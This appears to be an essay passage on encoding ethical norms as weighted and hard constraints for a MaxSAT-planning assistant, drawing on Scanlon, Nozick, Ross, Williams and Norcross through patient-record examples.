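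T. M. Scanlon's moral theory rules out adding up harms across people. A principle is acceptable if nobody could reasonably reject it, and each person's objection is considered separately. However many people have headaches, none of them has as strong an objection as the person who would die. But when an agent can save either one life or five, each person's objection is equally strong, so the numbers seem not to matter there either. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, finds that Scanlon's solution to this problem fails, and defends a rule that counts numbers in some trade-offs but not in others. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, calls the debate a stalemate. Both sides claim to treat people as equals, but "each counts for one" doesn't settle whether more people count for more.

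A weighted sum adds up the penalties for breaches regardless of who is harmed. This hardly matters when all the norms protect one patient, because Scanlon objects to adding up different people's losses. With several patients, the designer could have Z3 minimize the largest penalty borne by any one of them and use the total only to break ties. Suppose one plan exposes a single patient's record (5) and another delays three patients' records (4 each). Exposure has the lower total, 5 against 12, but Z3 would choose the delays under the new rule because the largest penalty for any one patient is 4 rather than 5.

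This rule puts saving one life ahead of preventing any number of headaches, and it still saves five lives rather than one. It does badly when individual losses differ only slightly, because it would let a thousand patients suffer a loss of 4.9 each to spare one patient a loss of 5.

A more flexible rule counts small harms only against harms of a similar size. A week's delay might count against an exposed record, and an hour's delay against a week's, but an hour's delay would never count against an exposed record. Norcross's chain shows why no weights can express this rule. If enough weeks outweigh the exposure and enough hours outweigh those weeks, then in any sum enough hours outweigh the exposure. Ranked levels can't express the rule either. To follow it, a program would have to know which harms conflict before deciding which ones count.

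### Rights as limits on what an agent may do

Robert Nozick objected to violating some rights in order to minimize rights violations overall, an approach he called a "utilitarianism of rights". He held that rights are "moral side constraints upon what we may do", as quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022). Lecture notes from Pomona College illustrate the difference with a sheriff who can prevent a riot that would kill ten innocent people by executing one. A sheriff who minimizes violations would carry out the execution, while one who treats rights as constraints would not.

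The wording of a norm can determine whether a MaxSAT agent acts like the first sheriff. Suppose a hacker will publish ten patients' records unless the assistant hands over one. If the norm is "no record becomes public", with a penalty of 5 for each record, handing one over incurs a penalty of 5 and refusing incurs 50. If the norm is "the assistant makes no record public", refusing incurs no penalty. Most of the norms in the earlier cases have the second form, but the vacuum robot's norm against letting people come to harm has the first.

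Rewording the norm doesn't help when the violations to be prevented are the agent's own later acts. If the assistant can avoid exposing ten records tomorrow only by exposing one today, a soft norm of either form favors exposing one today. Nozick's side constraint would rule out today's exposure. Making the norm hard doesn't give that result, because every plan now breaks the norm at some point and the solver returns "unsatisfiable". To get Nozick's answer, the designer would have to make the norm hard for the next action and soft for later ones.

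As with the airline checker, hard constraints work best for prohibitions, which an agent can usually obey by doing nothing. The designer can use hard constraints for the most serious prohibitions and soft constraints for duties to act. Ross similarly regards the duty not to harm people as more binding than the duty to help them, and says we wouldn't generally think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive.

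A car at speed can't do nothing, because braking, steering and carrying on may each hit someone. If "hit nobody" is a hard constraint, the car may get no plan. If it is the top level of a ranking, the car gets a plan that hits as few people as possible, which is the kind of minimizing Nozick rejected. So hard constraints can forbid acts that an agent can always refrain from, but they can't resolve every conflict.

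### What a justified breach leaves behind

Suppose sending the record unredacted was the best choice. The patient has still lost some privacy, and the hospital may owe her an explanation. Bernard Williams argued that when two moral claims conflict, the overridden one still has force. A person who made the right choice can reasonably regret what it involved and may have to make amends.

This doesn't refute the idea of choosing the lowest total. Norcross, who is sympathetic to adding up harms, distinguishes true dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, from conflicts in which even the best option is regrettable. But the sum alone doesn't represent what comes after the choice.

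A contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only after a breach, can supply part of it. For the patient's record, this could be "if the record goes out unredacted, tell the patient", with a weight of 3. When the assistant can reach her, the unredacted plan still has a penalty of 5 and now includes a message to her. When it can't, the plan violates the new obligation too, which raises its penalty to 8. The alternative has a penalty of 7, so the assistant redacts. That seems right, since a breach is worse when nobody can make up for it. The designer shouldn't also lower the weight on redaction because an apology will follow, since that would treat the apology as permission for the breach.

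The duty to tell the patient also has to carry over to later plans. If the solver runs again the next morning, its input includes nothing about the patient unless the program has saved the broken norms and enters them as fixed facts. Even then, the solver can choose to meet a deadline of weight 4 over a duty of weight 3 every day, and the patient may never be told. A hard constraint with a date, such as "tell her by Friday", would prevent that if the assistant can reach her.

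None of this is regret, which is an attitude rather than an action that a plan can include. At most, the encoding can ensure that the hospital's staff know what happened and to whom.

### Numbers that people can dispute

Defenders of explicit weights can answer that people who rely on informal judgement make the same trades without stating them. An authority that raises a speed limit accepts some deaths in return for shorter journeys, whether or not anyone writes down the rate. A patient cannot check Ross's "considered opinion" in advance, and two conscientious clerks may reach different opinions about the same record. With weights of 5, 4 and 3, an outsider can work out that the hospital will disclose a diagnosis to meet a deadline and obtain a signature, and can object before it happens.

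This is probably the best argument for weights, but a weight makes a tradeoff visible without justifying it. The effect of a weight also varies with the situation, so a patient would learn more from a list of typical conflicts and their outcomes than from the weights.

Judgement can also respond to facts that the constraints leave out, and inspecting the weights doesn't replace that. A clerk about to send the file may notice that the receptionist at the other clinic is the patient's former husband, and decide that privacy matters far more than usual. That fact affects the solver's plan only if a constraint covers it. If the clerk can overrule the plan but has to record why, the hospital keeps her judgement, other people can dispute her reason, and the programmer learns which constraint was missing.
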